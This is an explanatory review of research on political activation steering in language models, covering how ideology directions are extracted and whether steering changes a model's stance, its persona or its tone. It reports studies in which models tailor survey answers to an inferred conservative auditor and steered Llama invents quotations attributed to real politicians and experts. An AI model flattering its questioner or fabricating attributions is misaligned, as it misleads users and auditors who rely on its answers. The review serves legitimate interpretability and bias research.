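# Does political activation steering change a model's stance or select a different persona?

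## What political steering is, and three ways to read its effects

Political activation steering changes the politics of the text a large language model produces. A researcher finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates liberal from conservative text, then adds some amount of that direction to those numbers as the model runs, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Meta's open chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the unfinished sentence "Medicare for All would", about a proposal to put every American on public health insurance. The model wrote of universal coverage and a fairer system when steered one way, but when steered the other way it wrote "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the line to a Republican congressman.

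The push may have made the model conservative, or it may have made the model write as someone else. It may also have removed some of the caution with which chat models usually handle politics, so that the model gave a verdict. Telling these apart requires some idea of what the push does inside the model.

### How steering works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes a correction and adds the correction back in. Researchers call the running list the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, write the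 update, with some details left out, roughly as

r_ℓ = r_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here r_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network inside the layer) transforms what is already there. After the last layer, L, the model takes the dot product of r_L with a fixed vector u_t for each token t in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The probability that it writes t next is proportional to exp(u_t · r_L).

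An activation is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. A model represents a concept linearly if the point's position along some direction gives the amount of the concept. To find that direction, researchers usually run many labelled texts through the model, record the activations, and train a probe, which is a simple model that predicts the label from the activation. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, and together these weights form the direction. When the labels are political, the result is an ideology direction. The dot product of an activation with the ideology direction gives a score, which in Tam's work is positive for Republican-leaning text and negative for Democratic-leaning text.

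A successful probe shows that the label can be recovered from the activations. Whether the model makes any use of that information when it writes is a separate matter, and steering is the usual way to find out. The general formula is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, v the direction and α the steering strength. The sign of α picks the side. Its size means little without the convention behind it. In *The Amplifying Mirror* a strength of 0.15 stands for a change equal to 15% of the activation's length, while in a companion paper, Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, α runs from −6 to 6 and multiplies an arrow of length one.

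A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let h = (1, −0.5), and let v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one that points toward conservative text. The score before steering is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2, close to neutral. With α = 2, the activation becomes (2.2, 1.1) and the score becomes 2.2. With α = −2, the activation becomes (−0.2, −2.1) and the score becomes −1.8. The score always moves by exactly α because v has length one, so a shifted score is not evidence that steering changed the text. The text also depends on how later layers act on the altered activation.

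Suppose the first of the two numbers tracks how much the text sounds like a politician's speech. Steering with α = 2 raised that number from 1 to 2.2, although nobody intended to change it. If u is the direction for another property, also with length one, steering moves the activation along u by α(v · u), which is zero only when u is at right angles to v. An ideology direction that overlaps with directions for a speaking style or a temperament will therefore change those too. Most of the disagreement about political steering is about this overlap.

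### Personas and the Assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, articles, forum threads and other documents. Predicting the next token in a speech or a quarrel is much easier with some representation of who is talking, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that base models therefore learn to simulate many characters. These characters, real or invented, are called personas. The speaker is the persona whose words the model is generating.

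The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not had the second stage of training, is a clear example. When Tam gave it the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it continued in the voice of that conservative think tank. Given "The ACLU fights for", it wrote in the first person plural, as if it were the civil liberties group. The model continued each document the way such documents tend to go, so it would be odd to conclude that it held both sets of views.

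Next, in post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting it so that the Assistant's replies are more helpful, accurate and harmless. The Assistant becomes the default persona. After this stage, the same Llama model described both organisations from the outside, as an encyclopedia might. Likewise, the base model continued the Medicare sentence with "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained model explained what the proposal was. Both steered endings in the opening example therefore depart from a default in which the Assistant gives no verdict.

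### Three readings of the Medicare example

On the stance reading, steering changes the speaker's position but leaves the speaker the same. Here, a stance is a position that one speaker expresses consistently across wordings, formats and related questions, so one hostile sentence about Medicare for All does not establish one. If this reading is right, the Assistant is still talking after the rightward push but now opposes the proposal. It should oppose it when answering a yes-or-no question as well as in an essay, and its answers about a smaller public insurance scheme, or the taxes needed to pay for one, should be consistent with that opposition. It should still say that it is an AI system when asked what it is, and its manners and arithmetic should be much the same as before.

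On the speaker reading, steering changed whose words the model is producing. The added direction made a conservative congressman or a newspaper columnist a more likely source of the next sentence, and the model continued as that person would. The opinion on Medicare is then one of the character's traits, and others should appear with it, such as the character's vocabulary and favourite authorities, views on guns and schools that nobody asked about, and perhaps a byline or a biography. What the Assistant would say in its own voice may not have changed at all. A persona prompt, which is a written instruction to speak as a given character, should produce much the same text.

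According to the trait reading, the political change is a by-product of moving the model along some personality trait, such as hostility or bluntness, or away from its usual Assistant character. Marks and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions for traits like sycophancy or "evil" that researchers find by contrasting responses that show the trait with responses that do not. They also describe the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of many role-played characters to the default Assistant. On the trait reading, the word "nightmare" in the Medicare example reflects a change in tone or a lost habit of hedging, so the same push should also sharpen the tone of an answer about a bad restaurant. If an ideology direction overlaps with the Assistant Axis, pushing one way moves the model toward the Assistant and pushing the other way moves it away, so one side's endings should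 be more measured than the other's.

These readings can be true together. A single steering vector can have a component along each kind of change, and the proportions may differ between models or prompts. Stance and persona also overlap, since a persona's opinions are part of what makes it that persona. Still, a long interview with a steered model would come out differently under each reading.

### Holding a view and knowing who holds it

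A political scientist can sort speeches by party without agreeing with any of them. A language model needs a similar skill to predict how a speech continues, because that depends heavily on the speaker's political side. We should therefore expect to find an ideology direction in any competent model, even one whose Assistant has no political views.

Two studies obtained these directions without having the Assistant give an opinion of its own. Kim and colleagues had models generate statements in the voices of 552 American politicians, then trained probes to predict each politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale built from voting records. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama, so the text was written by other people. Tam acknowledges that, besides ideology, the direction encodes "who says what and for which side".

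Two models in the same family can both have partisan knowledge but differ in whether they express it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam added a narrower direction, linked to attacks on President Biden, to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. At α = 6, the partisan score rose by the same amount in each, 1.46 on average. The base model then called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model described their purpose. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan knowledge in place but stopped it from affecting the text. It cannot have done so completely, because the full partisan direction did change what the post-trained model wrote about Medicare.

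Factual beliefs offer a cleaner comparison because the right answers are known. A model will say that the Earth orbits the Sun, but deny it when told to play Aristotle. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then checked whether role-play moved the scores of falsehoods that the character would have believed. They found that prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on what they represented as true. Even fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a character's answers moved the scores of those falsehoods only 0.05 of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. Models can also represent what a character believes separately from what is true. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), probes on the activations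 of a 7-billion-parameter model separately estimated the beliefs of a story's protagonist and those of an all-knowing observer.

Politics has no such answer key. Without an agreed list of correct positions on an issue like health insurance, we can't calibrate a probe for what the model "really" thinks, and a probe trained on party labels is no substitute. This makes it appealing to define ideology by behaviour. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) treats ideology as a relatively stable pattern of expressed positions, and adds that each model has a family of such patterns, which depend on the role and instructions it receives. That seems right, and it means that a claim that steering moved "the model's stance" is incomplete unless it specifies which speaker's stance moved.

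### Why the answer matters

Several groups now use steering to reduce political bias. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, extracted directions from pairs of opposed statements based on the Political Compass Test, an ideology questionnaire, and used them to offset the lean they found. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) extends the approach across languages, moving activations toward a neutral point. US federal rules are likely to increase demand for such methods. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo to federal agencies, developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Pentagon issued template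 contract language in October 2026 to enforce the rule in its own purchases.

The rule separates what the Assistant volunteers from what a user requests, and how steering affects each depends on which of the three readings is right. If a direction represents the Assistant's stance, subtracting it removes what the rule forbids. If it represents partisan speakers, subtracting it may spoil the campaign speech that a user is entitled to ask for and leave the Assistant's own lean unchanged. If it mostly represents a trait, subtracting it may simply make the model hedge more, which would lower its measured bias without changing its positions.

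Audits run into the same problem. Auditors have good reason to distrust a model's answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that six leading models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the most partisan survey items, but on only 14–43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, propose looking inside the model to detect its "internal stance". They feed it a sentence and use a learned direction to predict how left- or right-leaning the model takes the sentence to be. This measures whether the model recognizes a sentence's political leaning, which it could do without agreeing with the sentence. In a live conversation, the score might also reflect the user's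 politics, which is how Tam is inclined to interpret the partisan direction.

Simulating voters, by contrast, depends on a model's knowledge of other people's views. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) described voters to seven models and added up the activity of components tied to each party. The resulting forecasts were often closer to real election surveys than forecasts from the models' own answers, and the method doesn't require a model to have a stance. Steering has done less well. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had models predict the votes of respondents to American election surveys. About 85% of the individual predictions were right, but the predicted vote shares of some demographic groups were off by 10 points or more, and intervening on Llama's activations did not reduce those group errors. To improve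 a simulation, steering has to make each simulated voter more like the particular person described. If the same direction shifted one general stance in every profile, it would move a retired churchgoer and a young union organiser the same way, and could correct one group's vote share only by distorting another's.

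## How an ideology direction is extracted and what it may encode

An ideology direction comes from comparing examples, and it can encode anything that differs between them. Kim and colleagues compare politicians, and several later studies reuse their method. Other groups compare opposed statements that are not attributed to any politician. This choice affects which of the three readings seems natural before anyone steers a model.

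### From 552 names to a direction

Kim and colleagues worked with three chat models of about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna. They asked each model to generate a statement by a named American politician, and began the reply themselves with "In 2019, [name] said that". They used 552 prompts that differed only in the name, one for each of the 551 people who served in the 116th Congress and one for the president. They recorded the activations at the end of this opening, before the model had produced any of the statement.

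The activations came from attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Llama-2 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there were 1,024 heads to examine, and each outputs a list of 128 numbers.

Each politician's label was a DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of ideology in American political science. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal devised the method, which places each lawmaker in a two-dimensional space and adjusts the positions until they reproduce recorded roll-call votes as well as possible. Lawmakers who usually vote together end up close to each other. Kim and colleagues used only the main dimension, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The second dimension captures divisions over matters such as region and race, which were important in some periods.

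The DW-NOMINATE score depends entirely on who votes with whom, which limits what it can measure. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes, citing earlier work on Congress, that votes in a strongly polarised legislature line up with the party split, and a single dimension fits them well even if lawmakers differ on several underlying issues. For a recent Congress, the score is close to a party label with gradations.

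For each head, Kim and colleagues then fitted a ridge regression. It predicts a politician's score as θ · x, where x is the head's output and θ is a list of 128 weights, chosen to minimise

Σ (y_i − θ · x_i)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here y_i is the true score of politician i. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. Without the second term, 128 weights could fit chance patterns in a small sample. The researchers trained each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured success by the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the politicians matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

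The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised these figures to between 0.864 and 0.885. Many heads in the middle layers did nearly as well as the best.

Two checks support the claim that the representation is linear and real. Small neural networks, which can also find nonlinear patterns, did no better overall than the linear probes, with correlations of 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872. When the researchers randomly shuffled the politicians' scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes were not simply finding a pattern in whatever labels they received.

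Neither check shows how much of the result comes from party alone. If two parties of equal size do not overlap on the scale, which is roughly true of the 116th Congress, a probe that sorted everyone by party but ordered the members of each party at random would still reach a rank correlation of 0.75. If its ordering within each party has a correlation of ρ_w with the true one, the overall figure is 0.75 + 0.25ρ_w. On these assumptions, Llama-2's 0.854 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 within parties. The best head therefore has some information about who is a moderate, but party alone would produce most of its score. Shuffling the labels cannot show this, because it destroys the party information as well as the ordering within parties.

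Kim and colleagues also applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 American news outlets. They asked each model for a statement from a news source and began its reply with the outlet's name and "reported that". They then compared the probes' predictions with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, a company that has left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score articles together. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. News outlets don't have DW-NOMINATE scores, so this rules out the possibility that the probes had only picked up memorised scores. But the source's name was again the only thing that changed between prompts, so the direction carries over from one kind of speaker (people) to another (organisations).

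### From the direction to steered essays

To steer a model, Kim and colleagues changed the outputs of the K heads whose probes had predicted best. At every token, they replaced each of these outputs with

x′ = x + ασθ

where θ is the head's own probe weights and σ is the standard deviation of its activations, which scales the push to the head's normal range. Negative α pushes toward the liberal side and positive α toward the conservative side. Each head's output passes through a fixed matrix Q on its way into the residual stream, so the intervention adds αΣσQθ there, summed over the chosen heads in that layer. This is the general formula h + αv, with v assembled from several heads.

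The three models wrote essays about nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech. The researchers again supplied the start of the reply, this time "Regarding [issue], I believe that". This wording forces the model to give a first-person opinion, which a chat model might otherwise avoid, but doesn't specify who "I" is. The experiment produced 1,134 essays, one for each combination of model, issue, K (six values from 16 to 96) and α (seven values from −30 to 30).

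GPT-4o rated every essay on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. To check these ratings, the researchers recruited three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans, who rated 21 essays by Llama-2. GPT-4o agreed closely with the average human rating (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the sample was small and came from one model. The more important limitation here is that GPT-4o was asked about "the political ideology of the writer", so a conservative essay would get the same rating whether the Assistant's stance had changed or the model was writing as a senator.

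Steering worked, but its effect varied by model and topic. When Kim and colleagues altered at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the slant of the essay was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. They suggest that Llama-2 is more sensitive to the intervention. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and weakest for free speech and trust in science. They conjecture that people hold a wider array of stances on those first two issues. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) use steerability to study what they call ideological depth, the robustness and complexity of a model's internal political representations.

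The direction also affected opinions on events that Llama-2 could not have seen in training. Given a neutral list of facts about the 2023 strike at three American carmakers, the model's response at α = −20 praised the workers' solidarity. At α = 20, the response was a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary. Responses about a 2024 law on nuclear energy supported it at both settings but for different reasons: climate and disadvantaged communities at one setting, and energy security at the other. The correlations between α and slant were 0.470 for the strike and 0.479 for the law. The model could therefore produce opinions that someone on a given side would probably hold about a new event, rather than only repeat stored ones. Both the stance reading and the speaker reading require this ability.

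An essay could be rated highly conservative and still contradict itself. Llama-2's sample essay on same-sex marriage at α = 20 opens with the claim that all individuals should be able to marry someone of their choice, regardless of gender. After a "However", it defines marriage as between a man and a woman and objects to the government having to recognise same-sex marriages. Someone with a settled view would be unlikely to write both. The steering seems to have added conservative material to a reply that already started in the model's usual way.

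Stronger steering made the essays less coherent. Beyond |α| = 30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the essays from each of the three models to be coherent. At α = −50, Mistral wrote about access to healthcare and then kept repeating "or are not able to work". Steering more strongly therefore cannot always fix a weak effect at α = 30.

The effect of steering also depended on the layer. In Llama-2, steering heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540 between α and slant, while steering the later layers had no effect (−0.022). Yet some late heads predicted the politicians' scores almost as well as any in the model, including one in layer 26 that reached 0.840 and ranked seventh. A head's activations can therefore predict these scores well but have little influence on the politics of the text. One plausible explanation is that the earlier layers determine what kind of text comes next,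 and that by layer 22 too little computation remains for steering to change it.

### A name brings more than a position

The prompts for Elizabeth Warren and Rand Paul differ only in the name, but the two politicians differ in party, state, allies, way of speaking and views on taxes. Ridge regression can use any of these differences that correlates with the DW-NOMINATE score across the 552 politicians, and no setting in the method favors differences of opinion over the others.

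Ridge regression cannot separate two properties that always occur together in its training data. Suppose a head has two outputs, x₁, which encodes the opinion that the coming statement will express, and x₂, which encodes which party's politician is speaking. If both equal the target y in every training example, the prediction is (θ₁ + θ₂)y, so its accuracy depends only on the sum of the weights. For a given sum, the penalty, θ₁² + θ₂², is smallest when the weights are equal. Ridge regression therefore sets θ₁ = θ₂, and steering along the resulting direction changes the opinion and the speaker by the same amount. Adding more politicians does not help if the two properties still match in all of them. Separating the properties would require examples in which they differ, such as a conservative politician defending a liberal policy.

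The standard notation also does not separate stance from persona. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) models steering as an attempt to imitate a change in a hidden "persona" variable, and its examples of that variable include political stance, formality and truthfulness.

To test how much of the signal comes from the politician's name itself, Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the probing with Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 but asked each model only to reverse the letters of the name. Probes on the resulting activations still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores, with best-head correlations of 0.771, 0.682 and 0.692. When the prompt asked for a political statement, the correlations were 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833.

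So the models retrieve a politician's side whenever the name appears, and the probe keeps most of its predictive power when the model has no statement to prepare. The political request does add something, since the ranking of heads by how well they predict under the letter-reversal prompt correlates only moderately (0.48 to 0.62) with their ranking under the political prompts. The model could be preparing an opinion or preparing to imitate the person. Nourji concludes that the probing signal is partly tied to politicians' identities. Nourji did not steer the models, however, so the part tied to identity may influence the text less than the rest does.

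Kim and colleagues' best evidence that their direction encodes more than politicians' names is that it also tracks slant in essays where no politician is named. They asked Mistral for essays on immigration and abortion and scored each token with a probe from layer 16. The score turned liberal at a passage on the benefits immigrants bring and conservative at one on the problems immigration can cause.

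However, the essays attribute arguments to speakers. The benefits of immigration appear in a sentence that begins "those who support immigration argue", and the problems appear in a sentence about "those who oppose immigration". The abortion essay assigns its arguments to "pro-choice advocates" and "pro-life advocates". A direction that marks whose side is being voiced would produce the same colours. A passage toward the end of the abortion essay would be more informative, because there the model writes without attribution that the right to choose is a fundamental human right. Comparing many such sentences with attributed ones would distinguish the two possibilities, but Kim and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and leave systematic evaluation to future work.

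The average scores also give some reason to doubt that the score measures the Assistant's own position. Across 90 unsteered essays per model, the mean score was slightly conservative for all three models: 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna. Yet GPT-4o rated all three models' unsteered "I believe that" statements as leaning liberal. This is weak evidence against using the raw score as a measure of what the model favours, because the prompts differed and a score of zero for a politician's name may not mean neutrality in an essay.

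Another reply, that the direction works across many tasks, has mixed support. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used it to steer models while they judged whether 240 short policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. With 32 heads altered, Llama-2 called more statements conservative the further left it was pushed, as a person on the far left might. The correlation between steering strength (α) and the average label had a magnitude of 0.97. Llama-3.1 was inconsistent, showing a weaker version of this pattern with 32 heads altered (0.55) and the reverse pattern with 64 (0.94). Steering also did not reliably change votes. When the prompt asked whether a liberal would choose Biden or Trump, the models chose Biden at every steering strength.

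Zhang extended this work in a thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), which acknowledges that the direction "likely mixes ideological content with elite recognition and partisan categorization". Zhang nevertheless sees this mixing as a strength. The direction affects judgements of statements and attempts at neutral rewriting. In a model that handles images, scores computed from official portraits of members of Congress correlated at 0.54 with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores. Zhang thinks a direction built on names would be unlikely to work so widely unless the models had fused identity, party and ideology into one representation.

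Wide transfer is weaker evidence for fusion than it looks, because a mixed vector should produce it whether or not the model stores opinion and speaker separately. In the two-output example above, the model does store them separately, yet the direction that ridge regression finds would affect tasks that depend on either. A better test is Zhang's proposed next step of building a direction from party manifestos or platforms and checking whether it can still identify the party behind a name, a speech or a portrait.

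### Directions from opposed statements

When the contrast is between statements, the examples don't name a politician. The table compares two such methods with the contrast between politicians and with the method used by Tam, who trained a probe to predict the party of each congressional tweet's author.

| Source of the direction | What varies | What stays fixed | Reading favoured in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
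| Kim and colleagues | The politician's name | The request and the opening of the reply | Speaker |
| Tam | The tweet and its author's party | The medium and the authors' profession | Speaker |
| Nadeem and colleagues | The position, and probably some of the subject matter and wording | The absence of a named speaker | Stance |
| Hu and colleagues | The position on a news event | The event and the general style of commentary | Stance, but with a partisan persona in the instructions |

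Nadeem and colleagues started with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which cover an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They turned each statement into a pair of opposing prompts, either by rewriting it or by using templates for agreement. They ran the prompts through a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model and trained a logistic regression at each of five layers to tell the two sides apart. This is a linear probe, like Kim's ridge regression, but it predicts a class instead of a score. After scaling the weights to length one, they either added the vector at its own layer or averaged the vectors from all five layers, giving more weight to those that separated the sides better.

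These prompts name no speaker, so the direction should depend less on the speaker's identity. But the two sides of each pair probably differ in topic or vocabulary as well as position. To make sure that the sides differed, the researchers kept only pairs whose sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning, had a cosine similarity below 0.15. Sentences on the same subject usually have similar embeddings, so a filter like this would tend to discard pairs such as "Taxes on the rich should rise" and "Taxes on the rich should fall", which differ by only one word. A direction built from the agreement templates could also partly encode agreeing and disagreeing, which is closer to a manner than to an ideology.

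The reported success is hard to interpret for a related reason. At α = 1, the averaged vector halved measured social bias, and the best single-layer vector cut economic bias by about 30%. The evaluation relies heavily on counting keywords, such as "equality" and "diversity" on one side and "traditional" and "heritage" on the other. The score is the difference between the two counts divided by their total, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A reply with none of the listed words therefore scores zero, the same as a balanced one, so a model could seem less biased because it had become vaguer rather than because it had moved to the centre. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that keyword lists may miss subtle bias and call for human evaluation.

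Hu and colleagues match their statements much more closely. They took 970 headlines, mostly American, from the news site AllSides and had GPT-4o comment on each event from the left and from the right, separately for four dimensions: economic (equality against markets), diplomatic (global against national), civil (liberty against authority) and social (progress against tradition). Both comments concern the same event, so they can't be told apart by subject matter. The researchers extracted vectors in three ways: subtracting the average activation for one side from that for the other, taking the main axis of variation among the differences between paired statements, and training a logistic regression. The regressions were the most accurate on new statements, with averages between 92% and 96% across eight models.

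Hu and colleagues used separate political dimensions to test whether a model represents "left" and "right" each as a single concept, and they found unexpected overlap between the two in the early layers of Llama-3 8B. At layer 8, the vector for economic equality, which they count as left, had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector for civil authority, which they count as right. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. Steering with a single left–right direction from an early layer could therefore shift several positions in unintended ways.

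The instructions may have reintroduced a speaker, though. The line "Pretend you are a [Political-leaning] assistant", followed by the concept that the assistant supports, appears above the printed examples of the data. If only GPT-4o received this instruction, it wrote the statements as two partisan characters, and any habits of style it gave them are part of the contrast. If the instruction also preceded the statements when the researchers recorded activations, the vectors directly separate two persona prompts. Mistral's template also places each statement where a user's message would go, so the model may represent it as the user's view.

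Steered replies can mix stance with manner even when the topic is fixed. Asked how inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, Mistral steered rightward at strength 2 replied "That's absolutely right!" and called inheritance a fantastic way to pass on assets. Steered leftward, it began "I would challenge that statement". These are the positions one would expect from economic conservatives and egalitarians, but the first reply also agrees warmly with the question's premise and the second disputes it. Asking the question with the opposite premise, that inheritance is illegitimate, could separate stance from manner, because a vector for economic views should then make the model steered rightward object. At strength 2.5, the rightward reply broke down into fragments such as "strongly believe that" and "fully support agree agree", which express agreement but have no economic content.

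Opposed statements are still the better starting point for measuring stance, because they vary the position while keeping the event the same. They don't guarantee a vector that encodes only stance, because a model trained to predict text will infer a likely author from almost any opinionated sentence, even when no author is named.

### An American cast of speakers

Kim and colleagues tested whether their direction encodes left and right in general, not just in American politics. They asked Llama-2 for a statement by a lawmaker from each of 411 parties around the world. They then compared the probe's predictions with scores from the Manifesto Project, which places parties on a left–right scale. The overall correlation was 0.531, against 0.870 for American lawmakers. It was 0.920 for New Zealand, 0.916 for Australia, 0.883 for Canada and 0.845 for the United Kingdom, but weak or negative for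 some other countries.

Two explanations are likely, and they have different implications for steering. Llama-2 may encode too little information about many foreign parties to place them ideologically, in which case no direction would predict their positions well. Or it may encode their positions along some other direction, in which case the American direction is less general than its name suggests.

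Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, with labels from a method like DW-NOMINATE applied to the Parliament's own votes. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama-2, 0.667 in Llama-3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen-2.5. Probes for American Congresses of the same period reached between 0.798 and 0.874, so the age of the data is not the main cause of the gap. Even a direction trained on European politicians does much worse, which suggests that lack of information explains a good part of the drop. Nourji's possible explanations include a shortage of English text about these politicians and a European left–right divide that does not quite match the American one.

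The same heads tend to predict politicians' positions well in both the American and European legislatures. Nourji ranked all the heads by how well they predicted each legislature, and the American and European rankings had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, well above their correlations with the ranking from the letter-reversal test. This suggests that the model uses many of the same heads to place politicians in both settings. It does not show that the directions are the same, because two probes on the same head can have weights at right angles to each other. Steering the model along the American direction would then leave its European left–right score at that head unchanged.

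The results so far fit both readings, since a model must have learned about a politician to predict either their opinions or their way of speaking. Steering a model on a question from outside the United States, such as whether the Netherlands should raise its pension age, would help tell the readings apart. A model steered toward a general conservative stance should give arguments that fit Dutch politics, while one steered toward an American conservative persona should use American conservatives' vocabulary, cite their authorities and perhaps bring in their opinion of Social Security.

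## What steered models write

Three studies steered the same chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, toward conservative text and got different results. When Tam gave it unfinished sentences, it wrote fluent attacks on liberal policies. When a second study gave it questions with two possible answers, steering mainly made it refuse more often. In a third, its English answers to the Political Compass Test moved to the right without any refusals. The studies built their steering directions differently. They also asked for different kinds of text, which affects how well the results fit a change of stance or a change of persona.

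### Tam's partisan direction

Tam's tweets date from September 2016 to February 2023. When Tam asked Llama for the party of a tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. To find out how much more information about party its activations contain, Tam trained a logistic regression on the residual stream at each of the 32 layers and measured its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and was 0.945 at layer 18. Tam steered at layer 18 because the direction is stable by then and enough layers remain for the change to affect the text.

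A simpler direction, the difference between the average Republican activation and the average Democratic one, had an AUC of only 0.715 at the same layer. Tam infers that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. That may be right, but a single dimension could also produce the gap. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is a party signal plus noise from the tweet's topic, and the second is the topic noise alone, which has the same average for both parties. The party averages then differ only in the first number, so the difference of means is (1, 0), and its scores are noisy. A probe can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which leaves only the party signal. The probe's direction is (1, −1), so steering with it would also change the topic, even though it identifies partisan text well.

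### Reversed positions, changed styles and invented sources

Tam steered responses to 150 prompts on contested issues such as health care, taxes and affirmative action, changing the activations by 15% to 30% of their length. Tam describes three recurring patterns: reversed positions, a change of register (each camp's style and vocabulary), and invented quotations attributed to real people and organisations. The table paraphrases five of Tam's examples, including what the model wrote when Tam removed the direction instead of amplifying it.

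| Prompt | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | be a step back for patients and doctors | give everyone fairer, comprehensive insurance | be a nightmare for taxpayers, according to Republican congressman Mo Brooks |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help low-paid workers but perhaps cost jobs | raise earnings for about 41 million workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute | cost the average family about $1,200 a year, according to the Cato Institute |
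| Repealing Obamacare would | cause a public health crisis | be "reckless", according to Democratic former senator Harry Reid | raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions, with three medical associations opposed |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a disaster for democracy, with a byline for Jonathan Turley | a "grave threat" to democracy, according to Barack Obama | a power grab by Trump, although a court of 13 would be constitutional |
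| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | the progressive wing of the Democrats, as a champion of workers | the radical left, with a byline for columnist Michael Barone |

On Medicare, steering in the two directions produced opposite verdicts. The minimum wage completions also favour opposite sides, but only through their choice of think tank. They don't contradict each other, because a higher minimum wage could both raise the earnings of 41 million workers and cost the average family $1,200.

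Both Obamacare completions oppose repeal. Tam counts the difference between them as a change of register, because one quotes a politician and the other cites the American Cancer Society, the American Diabetes Association and the American Heart Association. But conservatives don't typically cite medical associations as authorities, and a conservative writer would more likely have supported repeal. Steering to the right changed the source without producing a conservative position or a recognisably conservative style.

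The Supreme Court example is odder because steering in each direction mostly produced the other side's case. "Packing" the court means adding seats to change its political balance, an idea that some Democrats took up in 2020 and most Republicans oppose. When steered left, the model wrote text in which Obama condemned the idea. When steered right, it first blamed Trump, then argued, as supporters of expansion do, that Congress has changed the number of justices before and could lawfully set it at 13.

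The expected change of position therefore appears in two of the four policy examples. We can infer little about the other prompts from this, since Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 showed each pattern. Tam also doesn't print unsteered completions beside the steered ones, so it is unclear how often the model would have quoted someone without steering.

The invented quotations are Tam's most distinctive finding. The one attributed to Mo Brooks, which included a tax increase of 20–30%, appeared at a steering strength of 0.15, the lowest tested. Tam could not trace the statements to the people named. In the full set, steering left produced statements attributed to Anthony Fauci, Rochelle Walensky, Peter Hotez, Leana Wen and Senator Debbie Stabenow, while steering right produced statements attributed to Marc Siegel and Paul Offit. Siegel, a Fox News medical contributor, makes sense as a conservative's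 source, but Offit fits poorly because he is a vaccine scientist best known for arguing against the anti-vaccine movement.

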